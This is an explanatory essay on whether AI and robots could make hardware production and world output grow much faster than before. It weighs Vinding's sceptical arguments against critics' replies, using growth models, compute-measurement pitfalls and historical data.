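# Could AI make hardware production grow much faster than it has in the past? Hardware scaling, software efficiency and economic growth

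## The growth rates in question and how they are measured

Hardware scaling is growth in the number of machines and facilities that people build and use, such as chips, data centres, robots, factories and power plants. A chipmaker that builds a second plant identical to its first is scaling hardware. The term doesn't cover improvements to each machine, such as getting more calculations out of the same piece of silicon. Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence to make hardware, and with it the world economy, grow faster than ever before. They think AI systems and robots will take over most of the work of designing, building and running machines, so that the supply of human workers will no longer limit how fast the number of machines can grow.

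Others think this account doesn't explain why the production and deployment of hardware would grow far faster than before. Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, and computers have been better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet the world economy grows more slowly now than it did in the 1960s. The question is hard to answer partly because "faster" can mean several things.

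### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of output is how much an economy or industry makes in a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next. Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate. The table shows four imaginary robot industries that each make 100 robots in year 0.

| Year | Steady 3% growth | Output doubles once, otherwise 3% growth | Steady 12% growth | Growth of 3%, then 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% |
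|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 206 | 112 | 103 |
| 2 | 106 | 212 | 125 | 109 |
| 3 | 109 | 219 | 140 | 122 |
| 4 | 113 | 225 | 157 | 152 |
| 5 | 116 | 232 | 176 | 224 |
| 6 | 119 | 239 | 197 | 440 |

The industry that doubles once returns to 3 percent growth after the first year, but its output stays permanently higher than it would otherwise have been. The 12 percent industry overtakes it in the ninth year. The accelerating industry is hard to distinguish from the 3 percent one for the first two years, but by the sixth it has overtaken all the others. It is therefore hard to tell from a year or two of data which column an economy is in.

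Doubling times make growth rates easier to compare. At a constant annual rate g, written as a decimal, a quantity doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. For small rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 years | 1.03 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 12% | 6.1 years | 3.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
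| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by roughly 12 percent a year in the early 2020s. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set 30 percent a year as the threshold for "explosive growth" of world output, and the phrase has that meaning here unless the text says otherwise. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, instead call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, whatever the rate is. Some forecasts go far beyond 30 percent. An economy that doubled every two months, for example, would grow by 6,300 percent a year. Evidence that makes 30 percent plausible may not support a claim of that size.

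When a system reinvests a fixed share of its output, the growth rate of its inputs rises only if output increases more than in proportion to those inputs. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) illustrate this in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* with a system that has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. Once inputs have reached 400, another 1 percent takes 4 units. If output has doubled to 40 and the system still reinvests a tenth, growth stays at 1 percent. If output has risen to 50, the system reinvests 5 units and growth rises to 1.25 percent. If output has reached only 30, it reinvests 3 units and growth falls to 0.75 percent.

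*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for technology in general. Suppose the yearly improvement in the level of technology, A, is proportional to A raised to the power ε when the number of researchers and other outside inputs are fixed. The growth rate is the improvement divided by A, so it is proportional to A raised to the power ε − 1. When ε is below one, growth slows as technology advances. Growth is constant only when ε is exactly one. When ε is above one, the growth rate keeps rising and each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, which mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date, though no real process does. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ε can change as technology advances, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect any period of accelerating growth to be the early part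 of an S-shaped curve that flattens near physical limits.

Growth can be fast without accelerating and without new technology. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider machines that can do all the work people do, including building more machines. If each machine can build one more in a year, and the owners use all of them for that, the number of machines doubles every year for as long as materials last, even if the design never improves. This is pure scaling-based growth. If the design also improves, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second, in which case growth accelerates.

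### AI capacity as a product of three factors

For AI, the number of machines is only part of what matters. AI capacity, the total amount of AI work available, is a product:

AI capacity = number of chips × computing power per chip × software efficiency

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of computing power yields, and it rises when researchers find better algorithms. For training, the process that fits a model to data, the equivalent measure is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. As one simple measure of progress, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

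Since the factors multiply, their growth factors multiply too. If in one year the number of chips doubles, the average chip becomes 1.5 times as powerful, and software efficiency triples, AI capacity becomes 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 times as large, an increase of 800 percent. Adding the separate increases of 100, 50 and 200 percent would give only 350 percent. Only the doubling of chips counts as hardware scaling. Without it, capacity would still have become 4.5 times as large, so rapid growth in AI capacity is poor evidence that the number of factories is growing.

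Published figures often combine two of the factors, the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports computing power in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the conversion uses each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, so a chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two. Multiplying growth in H100-equivalents by the improvement in chips would therefore count that improvement twice.

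Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, than in the quarter before, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful (2 ÷ 1.65). An analyst who mistook the doubling for growth in the number of chips, and then multiplied by 1.2 to account for better chips, would conclude that computing power had grown 2.4 times instead of 2.

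Price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, can be double-counted in the same way. Total computing power equals the number of chips times the computing power per chip, and it also equals dollars spent times price-performance. Either formula works, but an estimate that starts from total computing power and then adds a bonus for cheaper computing counts the same progress twice, because the total already includes gains in price-performance.

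Electrical capacity is a rougher measure of the number of machines. Epoch AI reports that the electrical capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while its computing power quadrupled each year. Computing power per watt therefore grew by about a third each year, and the rest of the growth came from a larger fleet.

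H100-equivalents are approximate even when analysts use them correctly, because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they move data. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the constraint. It can be much less accurate for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps. Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so peak arithmetic speed left out a good part of the increase.

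Growth figures also differ depending on whether they describe the stock of machines or the additions to it. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means a doubling every nine months, and estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. These figures are compatible because a young stock can grow faster than the additions to it. If additions held steady, the stock would still grow every year, but by a shrinking percentage.

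### The long-run record of world output

The growth of the world economy accelerated over most of recorded history. Davidson notes that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. The economy's doubling time therefore fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23. Population growth also accelerated. In rounded figures from Davidson and colleagues, world population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, the last ending in 2000.

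Estimates of output in the distant past are rough, but a simple hyperbolic curve fits the series fairly well back to 10,000 BCE. If extended forward, the curve goes to infinity by 2047. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating, but the curve's fit also suggests that steady growth is unusual in the longer record.

The modern figures are better, and they show that the acceleration ended. World output grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. The economy doubled roughly three times after 1960 while its growth rate fell. On the usual estimates, growth had been faster at the end of every earlier stretch of three doublings than at the start. Slower population growth explains much of the decline, but not all. The change is smaller in the richest countries, where output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years.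 Davidson thinks the long acceleration and the recent steadiness together justify neither ruling out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expecting it, which seems fair if we set aside the causes of these trends.

In its latest figures, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and in October 2026 forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF weights countries by purchasing power, which gives fast-growing poorer economies a larger share than market exchange rates do. Its figures therefore tend to run higher than a series at market rates, and they do not mark a recovery from the 2010s. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that the IMF sees war and expensive energy holding some economies back while demand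 for AI equipment lifts others, rather than a simple slowdown or an acceleration.

### Why investment could not multiply labour

Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing its output. Machines and buildings are accumulable, but workers today are not. A firm with money to spare can order a second machine tool and have it running within months. It can also hire people away from other firms, but that doesn't enlarge the economy's workforce. The size of the workforce depends on how many children parents raised some twenty years earlier and how many workers come from abroad, not on any company's investment plan.

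Labour severely limits growth because production needs both machines and workers. A second lathe is of little use to someone who can tend only one. Trammell and Korinek explain that capital accumulates with output while labour does not, and that the scarcer of the two limits production. Rich countries have therefore had to grow mainly by making each worker more productive, which requires new technology and researchers to develop it.

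Before the late nineteenth century, people were accumulable, because more output fed more people. More people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Davidson attributes the long acceleration in growth to this loop, and the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that came as countries grew richer. From about 1880, higher output no longer led to more people in the leading economies. The transition reached poorer countries later, which is why world population could still double between 1960 and 2000.

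If AI and robots can stand in for workers, the missing input becomes something that money can buy. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows, but allows that other bottlenecks may lie behind it. How much would change if machines did the work is the point on which opinion divides, and there are four main positions:

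- Hardware production will keep to roughly its past rates, because machines have been replacing workers gradually for generations and much besides labour limits how quickly factories can multiply.
- Machines that replace workers will remove the limit on expansion, so that the stock of machines can grow as fast as machines can build more of themselves, even without better designs.
- Software research and hardware research will speed each other up, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising.
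- The tasks left to people will hold everything back, so that even very capable AI brings a higher level of output, or a somewhat higher growth rate, but not explosive growth.

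## The case that hardware will keep growing at familiar rates

*Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding, 2021) lists trends in economics and computing as evidence against a great acceleration in growth. Magnus Vinding later built these trends into a wider account of where growth comes from. He expects AI to keep improving and machines to keep overtaking people in one skill after another, but he doubts that this will make factories, power plants and robots multiply much faster than they have in recent decades.

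Vinding's view leaves room for large absolute growth. If the world economy grew by 3 percent a year for 200 years, the output added in the last year alone would be 11 times today's total output. He thinks growth rates will more likely drift down, but even then the absolute gains could be vast. He does not claim that AI is harmless or that technology in general is close to its ceiling. He is arguing against a growth explosion, and he gives a less than 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will lead to an economy that doubles in under a year. His scepticism is therefore firmest about forecasts well beyond the 30 percent threshold. He regards each of his arguments as weak evidence on its own and rests his case on their combination.

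### Human thinking as one bottleneck among many

Vinding separates two meanings of "intelligence". One is an individual's cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests try to measure. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, such as putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon, which takes tools, materials and organisation as well as clever people. He sets out two models of growth. In the first, individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck, so the economy might double in months or weeks once machines surpass people in enough cognitive abilities. In the second, which he prefers, individual cognitive ability is one important bottleneck among many, machines overtake people over decades or longer, and technology advances roughly along its existing trend lines.

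Vinding's historical evidence is that human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while tools and shared knowledge have changed enormously. By 1950, machines were already helping to make better machines, and the economy depended so heavily on combustion engines and telephones that if they had vanished, growth would have stopped until people reinvented them. He thinks hardware production in particular depends on how sophisticated existing hardware is, and that better planning or code can improve that hardware only so far.

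Neither observation is quite conclusive. Human brains did not grow between 20,000 BCE and 1500, but there were thousands of times more of them by the end. The record is therefore evidence against the idea that smarter individuals drive growth, but much weaker evidence against the idea that more workers and inventors do. Removing every engine in 1950 would have halted growth, but so would removing every worker. Engines and workers were both necessary, but this doesn't show which was scarce, and a firm could order more engines.

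The general point about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls them weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises a related objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the case for self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people relies on growth assumptions without enough support.

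Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, roughly estimate the chance that an unforeseen bottleneck will limit growth. After the rise of agriculture, world growth sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (some thirtyfold) before slow population growth held it back. Treating that as one new bottleneck per 1.5 orders of magnitude, they put the chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold at 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 40 percent. After considering energy, land and capital, they settle on a lower figure and think such inputs are unlikely to keep growth under 30 percent. A probability based on a single past case is weak evidence. Still, they take the possibility seriously even though they find explosive growth about as likely as not this century. Vinding's point also still holds that if labour stops limiting growth, something else may start to, and we can't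 tell from history how soon.

### Automation without acceleration

Vinding argues that if human thinking were the main limit on economic growth, growth should have risen as computers took over more of that thinking. Computers are now central to science and engineering, yet world growth has fallen since the 1960s. He asks why computers surpassing people at planning or programming should speed up growth when surpassing them at arithmetic did not.

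The best measurements of this history come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a study of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the tasks each sector requires and estimate which ones machines performed in each decade. In private business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over nearly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, slightly less after 2000. American growth did not speed up in response, so wide and lasting automation is compatible with familiar growth rates.

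Jones and Tonetti's accounting also counts against Vinding's suggestion that superhuman software may have had diminishing effects on growth. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on new tasks, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, would have disappeared. On these figures, automation kept growth from collapsing, even if it did not raise the growth rate.

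The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, though. If tasks are even harder to substitute for one another than assumed, the minimum loss falls to 57 percent. If the AI tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and workers shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, leaving little basis for a counterfactual.

Why, then, did growth fall? The main reply to Vinding is that population growth slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu rely here on semi-endogenous growth theory, in which new ideas drive productivity and each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. Let β be the percentage by which research effort must rise, after technology has advanced by 1 percent, to keep progress at the same rate. Steady progress then requires that

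growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort ÷ β.

For the American economy, an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues amounts to a β of about 3.1. At that value, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year sustains productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year. If effort grows by only 2 percent, productivity growth falls to about 0.65 percent. When an economy's supply of people grows more slowly, its research effort and output will eventually grow more slowly too, however good its computers are. The same theory also explains the earlier acceleration.

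Vinding accepts that population affects growth but denies that it is the only factor. American productivity growth fell gradually for decades while the number of researchers rose steeply. He also cites an estimate that a growing population produced only about a fifth of American growth since the 1950s, and that most of the rest came from gains that no country can repeat indefinitely, such as moving people into jobs that suit them better.

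Long-run growth data provide further evidence that something changed in the middle of the twentieth century. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to the long-run record. Vinding notes that nearly all the actual growth rates from 1600 to 1970 fall in the model's high percentiles, and all those from 1980 to 2019 fall in its low ones. The model is missing something, since it predicts too little growth for centuries and then too much for forty years. Vinding thinks growth rates may have peaked permanently around 1960. But the demographic transition would produce the same pattern, and if that is the cause, the peak need not be permanent, provided machines can make up for slower population growth.

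The economist Robert Gordon, on whom Vinding draws, thinks the leading economies have already made many of the easiest inventions. Critics answer that an observer in the year 1 could have called farming, cities and trade the great one-off gains and wrongly concluded that growth had peaked. Inventors have always taken the easiest gains first, but for most of history growth rose anyway because more and more people were looking for new ones. Vinding responds that antiquity had no advance comparable to sending messages at the speed of light, which no later invention can beat, and no sustained fall in growth afterward. Both sides expect easy ideas to run out, so that alone can't settle the disagreement. It is unclear whether research effort can again grow fast enough to compensate. It hasn't over the past sixty years, but during that time only people could do most of the research.

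Vinding also cites economists' long-range projections, most of which show growth continuing to decline, as a significant though not decisive reason for doubt. These projections mostly extend past trends, so they add little evidence beyond the trends themselves. Economists' views are also no longer so uniform. Jones, for example, finds it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

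### Machines near their physical limits

Many important machines can't get much more efficient. Electric motors and pumps already turn around 90 percent of the energy they receive into useful work, and the best solar panels capture more than 40 percent of the energy in sunlight, so no future design can be ten times as efficient. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, must end because no transistor can be smaller than an atom, and quantum effects interfere before that. Vinding points to supercomputers as evidence of a slowdown. The performance of the world's 500th fastest machine rose exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010 and then more and more slowly. By 2021 the 500 fastest machines together were less powerful than the single fastest would have been if the earlier trend had continued. He did not expect software to make up the difference,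 because it had largely advanced in step with hardware.

One reply is that progress comes mostly from new technologies rather than from perfecting old ones. A motor that wastes only a tenth of its electricity has little room to improve, but that doesn't limit how much electricity a new kind of power station can generate. Other common processes are far from their limits. In mild weather, when it is 10°C warmer indoors than outdoors, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while current ones deliver about four. A typical field turns around 0.1 percent of the sunlight that falls on it into food, and only about 1 percent of the energy that mines use to crush rock goes into breaking it. Vinding grants that such room exists and says his examples were never meant to be representative. He claims only that as more technologies reach their ceilings, the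 broad simultaneous progress of the mid-twentieth century becomes harder to repeat. That seems right, but it is only a modest reason to doubt that hardware production could grow much faster.

A limit on efficiency is also different from a limit on quantity. Nobody can make a motor that is 200 percent efficient, but a manufacturer can build a million more at 90 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far away the limits on quantity are. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million habitable square kilometres. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit still used as much energy and land as it does now. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take between 17 and 18 years, so these limits would make an explosion short but wouldn't prevent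 it.

At ordinary growth rates, physical limits are far off. In *The future of growth*, Vinding estimates that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would require the whole surface of the Earth, oceans included, after about 400 years and the Sun's entire output within 1,350. He takes this as a sign that growth must slow well before it reaches the limit, and perhaps has already begun to. But a limit four centuries away does little to explain a slowdown that began in the 1960s. The argument from physical limits still matters a good deal for hardware, because where machines have stopped improving, further growth has to come from making more of them.

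### Paying for more machines

Adding computing power by making more of the same machine costs more than buyers are used to, because they are used to falling prices. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of a given amount of computing power halves about every two and a half years, so a dollar buys 32 percent more each year. A firm whose computing budget grows by 3 percent a year can therefore buy 36 percent more computing power each year. If prices stopped falling, the same budget would buy only 3 percent more. To keep up the old pace, the firm would have to raise its spending by 36 percent a year, and after ten years it would be spending more than 21 times its starting budget instead of 1.3 times.

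Vinding adds that funds for investment would also grow more slowly, because better machines have been a large source of the economic growth that supplies those funds. When efficiency gains end, there are fewer new dollars to invest, and each dollar buys less expansion than it otherwise would. An industry can avoid this slowdown by taking a larger share of total spending, but not for long. One that starts at 1 percent of world output and grows by 30 percent a year, while the world economy grows by 3 percent, would account for all of that output in about 20 years.

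In his 2021 list, Vinding wrote that the growth in computing power behind the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018, and that much of it had been unsustainable given the mounting losses at the AI company DeepMind. But the boom resumed on a far larger scale, and the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. Even so, AI hardware can outgrow the economy for only some years by drawing money from other uses. It can do so indefinitely only if the economy speeds up as well.

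The cost argument is weakest in assuming that world output will keep growing by 3 percent a year whatever the new machines do, which is the basis for the 20-year figure. If the machines could replace workers, each one would increase output, and so the money available to build more. An end to efficiency gains would remove one source of growth without limiting the return on an additional machine, whereas a shortage of something else the machine needs would limit that return. The cost argument therefore holds if labour or another scarce input continues to limit production, but it can't by itself show that one will.

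### Replacement one task at a time

Vinding's most distinctive argument is that machines will replace people gradually. Machines have been passing people in one task after another for centuries, from harvesting to lifting to calculation, so he thinks there will be no single date on which they become better than workers and buyers rush to switch. If this continues at the usual pace, and firms buy machines roughly in proportion to their advantage over workers, no backlog of demand will build up, and production will keep growing at familiar rates.

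He illustrates this with the 12 percent annual growth in industrial robots. If the stock starts at 100 and no robots are retired, there are 965 after 20 years, and the 103 added in the last year outnumber the original stock. After 40 years there are about 9,300, with nearly 1,000 added in a year. The growth rate is the same throughout, but someone comparing the start and end of that period might well describe a robot explosion.

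Vinding concludes that even if robots became the workforce that matters, and output per robot did not rise, the economy would grow by no more than 12 percent a year. That is well short of explosive growth, but it is four times the present rate. Hardware growing at familiar rates could therefore still make the economy grow much faster than it does now, once hardware does most of the work.

Critics object to any use of current robot figures because they expect a more general kind of machine, still immature today, to improve faster than existing robots and then displace them. Another objection applies even if replacement is gradual. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that when every task is needed and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first, because it removes the final bottlenecks. In their simplest model, machines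 do automated tasks in unlimited quantity and workers move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily one can replace another) is one half, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − f)², where f is the automated share.

The table applies this formula to two kinds of steady automation. Each year, machines take over either 1 percent of all the original tasks or 2 percent of the tasks that people still do.

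| Automated share at start of year | Output growth if machines take over 1% of all tasks | Output growth if machines take over 2% of remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 10.8% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 23.5% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 56% | 4.1% |
| 98% | 300% | 4.1% |

Both columns describe gradual replacement with no sudden jump in what machines can do, but only the first leads to an explosion. The contrast shows that Vinding's argument holds only if "gradual" means that machines take over fewer tasks each year as fewer remain. The levels are not forecasts, because no real machine can do an unlimited amount of work.

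Jones and Tonetti's estimates imply that American business automated about 0.9 percent of all tasks a year between 1950 and 1975, 0.7 percent a year over the next quarter-century and 0.4 percent a year after 2000. Throughout, machines took over close to 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. When Jones and Tonetti extend historical patterns in a fuller model, in which automation also speeds up the search for new ideas, economic growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. These results give reasonable support to Vinding's expectation of familiar rates for the next half-century, provided that AI continues past patterns of automation.

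Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that full automation will take so long. They consider a case in which automation eventually raises world output 10,000-fold. Spread evenly over 80 years, that growth would average about 12 percent a year and never cross the 30 percent threshold. But in the widest plausible gap they find in the literature, AI that can do everything needs about ten orders of magnitude more training computation than AI that first shows up in economic statistics. They expect more chips, better chips and better algorithms to close that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. The same 10,000-fold rise over 35 years would average 30 percent a year.

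## The case that replacing workers removes the limit on expansion

Vinding's critics accept that machines have been replacing people for two centuries without speeding up growth. They expect the next stage to be different, because machines that could do nearly everything a worker does would let an economy buy more labour in the way it now buys more lathes. One critic, in a public debate with Vinding, reduced the argument to four premises:

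1. People are still the best available means of doing some of the tasks that growth depends on.
2. Money can't quickly produce more people. A new worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, nobody can invest in creating one and collect the return, and each works only about eight hours a day.
3. AI systems and robots will at some point do these tasks as well as people.
4. AI systems and robots do not share those limits.

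If all four are true, the supply of labour can grow as fast as investors pay for it. Vinding had objected that hardware is unlikely to expand greatly without large gains in efficiency. The critic replied that making a skilled worker in days instead of 20 years would be a huge gain in efficiency.

Vinding agrees that machines will match people, but he sees people as only one bottleneck among many. The critic expects future AI to quickly take over far more tasks than past machines did.

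The premises cover only "some" tasks, but any essential task left to people would still limit production. The conclusion therefore follows only if machines can do practically everything needed to make more machines, and partial automation has weaker effects.

Machines are still well short of replacing workers in physical work. Epoch AI finds that robots can reliably pick thousands of types of object in warehouses, where the surroundings are stable and designed for them. They become less reliable as tasks get longer or surroundings more varied, and developers have rarely shown a robot applying its skills to new tasks without extensive retraining. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people. Working longer hours makes up for part of the difference in speed, though not for tasks that robots can't do. A robot that works 20 hours at a third of human speed does nearly seven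 hours' worth of human work.

### A better technology that starts from behind

The critic used an example of two technologies to show why current growth rates may mislead. Technology A gets 5 percent better each year, and its use grows by 10 percent a year. Technology B does the same kind of work and gets 20 percent better each year, but it is still worse than A. If B starts a quarter as good as A, it gains about 14 percent on A each year (1.20 ÷ 1.05) and catches up in just over ten years. Until then, few firms have a reason to buy it. Once B is ahead, the critic expects the use of machines for this work to grow by more than 20 percent a year, perhaps after a delay while manufacturers build factories.

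For office work, A is today's productivity software and B is AI. For physical work, A is conventional robotics and B is robots controlled by foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

This is a good reason not to assume that the number of robots will keep growing by 12 percent a year. The critic compared that assumption to using today's rate of fusion plant construction to predict the rate once fusion is the cheapest source of energy. Early growth rates can also be misleadingly high. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extends current trends to 2031 and arrives at about 75 million humanoid robots, but calls this figure much more speculative than those for other robots because the present growth of humanoids is probably anomalous.

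Vinding answered that fusion plants make one product, so they could become competitive all at once, whereas robots overtake people at one skill after another and already do much useful work. Which comparison is better depends largely on whether robots can apply what they learn to new tasks. Robots could pass workers at many tasks within a few years if one model can pick up new tasks with little retraining, but Vinding's gradual replacement is the better description if each task needs its own long training.

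The example also assumes its main result, that a 20 percent improvement leads to more than 20 percent growth in use, without explaining why this should happen or how long the growth should last. Replacement by itself can produce only a temporary boom. Suppose the total amount of some kind of work grows by 3 percent a year, robots do 1 percent of it at first, and the ratio of robot work to human work doubles each year. The robots' share then rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near 100 percent.

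| Year | Share of the work that robots do | Growth in the number of robots over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 104% |
| 3 | 7% | 92% |
| 6 | 39% | 48% |
| 9 | 84% | 12% |
| 12 | 98% | 4% |

The number of robots rises about 139-fold in 12 years, but its growth rate falls towards 3 percent, the rate at which the amount of work grows. Excluding replacements for worn-out robots, manufacturers would sell about a quarter as many robots in the thirteenth year as in the seventh. Anyone deciding whether to build a robot factory would have to allow for this drop in sales.

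The critic agreed that more hardware would raise some growth rates without causing a growth explosion, and based the case for an explosion on improving software. The hardware boom can last only if demand for machine work keeps growing quickly. That could happen if machines kept getting cheaper, or if their output paid for more machines. Economists have studied the second possibility in more detail.

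### Growth with a fixed workforce and with machine workers

In the standard models, the stock of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) grows when investment exceeds wear:

growth rate of capital = s × Y/K − d.

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest, Y/K is a year's output per unit of capital, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Rough illustrative values for a modern economy are 25 percent for s, one third for Y/K and 5 percent for d. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3 percent a year.

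With a fixed number of workers and no new technology, this growth soon stops. In a common textbook version, output is proportional to the cube root of capital, so doubling the capital raises output by only 26 percent. Output per unit of capital then falls from 0.33 to 0.21, and the growth rate of capital falls from 3.3 to about 0.2 percent. Growth ends when capital is 2.15 times its starting level and output 1.29 times, because all investment then goes into replacing what wears out. Real economies have kept growing because of new technology.

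If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, returns no longer fall in this way. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, output is AK + BL, where L is the number of workers and B is what each produces. A is the output of a unit of capital, or the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate, the workers' contribution becomes negligible and the growth rate settles at

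growth rate = s × A − d.

Neither A nor the growth rate falls as the number of machines rises. Economists call this an AK model. If A is one third, the economy still grows by 3.3 percent a year after capital has doubled, and after it has doubled ten more times. This growth requires no new inventions or additional people.

But 3.3 percent is about as fast as the world economy grows now. Replacing workers would remove the limit on the number of machines, but at today's rough values that number would not grow any faster. For it to grow much faster, people would have to reinvest more, or each unit of capital would have to produce more.

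### What would raise the rate

The next table changes reinvestment and output per unit of capital, keeping wear at 5 percent a year.

| Share of output reinvested | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 11.7% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 28.3% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 30% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 45% |

At today's output per unit of capital, even an economy that reinvested everything would grow at just under 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. The growth rate with full reinvestment is called the self-reproduction rate, and it could be much higher in an economy that consisted mostly of machines making machines. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), the researcher Damon Binder discusses how fast such an economy might grow.

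Reinvestment might rise if machines did the work. People who live mainly on income from capital save a larger share of their income than people who live on wages, and full automation would shift income towards owners of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu also point to the high saving rates of Japan, China and Singapore. But Trammell and Korinek cite models in which retired people own most of the capital and spend much of what it earns, so automation could reduce saving.

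Cheap machine workers could have a larger effect. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that can invest in AI workers as well as in ordinary capital, with no improvement in technology. The growth rate in their model reaches 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7).

They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, an economy would have to save 20 percent of its output, an ordinary rate, to grow by 30 percent a year. At $50,000 it would have to save 46 percent, and at $150,000 all of its output. Delays of a few years between spending the money and getting the workers would reduce growth only slightly.

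The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot's body, and it assumes software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. The model treats wear as negligible next to 30 percent growth. If the whole stock wore out at 10 percent a year, the required saving rate would rise from 20 to about 27 percent.

A more serious difficulty is how little equipment each AI worker would have. Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 for each worker. Growth in their model is fastest when AI workers make up 70 percent of the value of AI workers and other capital combined. Each $15,000 AI worker would then have about $6,400 of buildings, tools and other capital, roughly 1/66 of the present figure. Their formula allows this because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between workers and equipment, so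 many workers with few tools can still produce a lot. Trammell and Korinek report that the real elasticity is at most one. The lack of equipment would matter more for robots building a power station, which need cranes and steel, than for an AI system drafting contracts, which needs no office.

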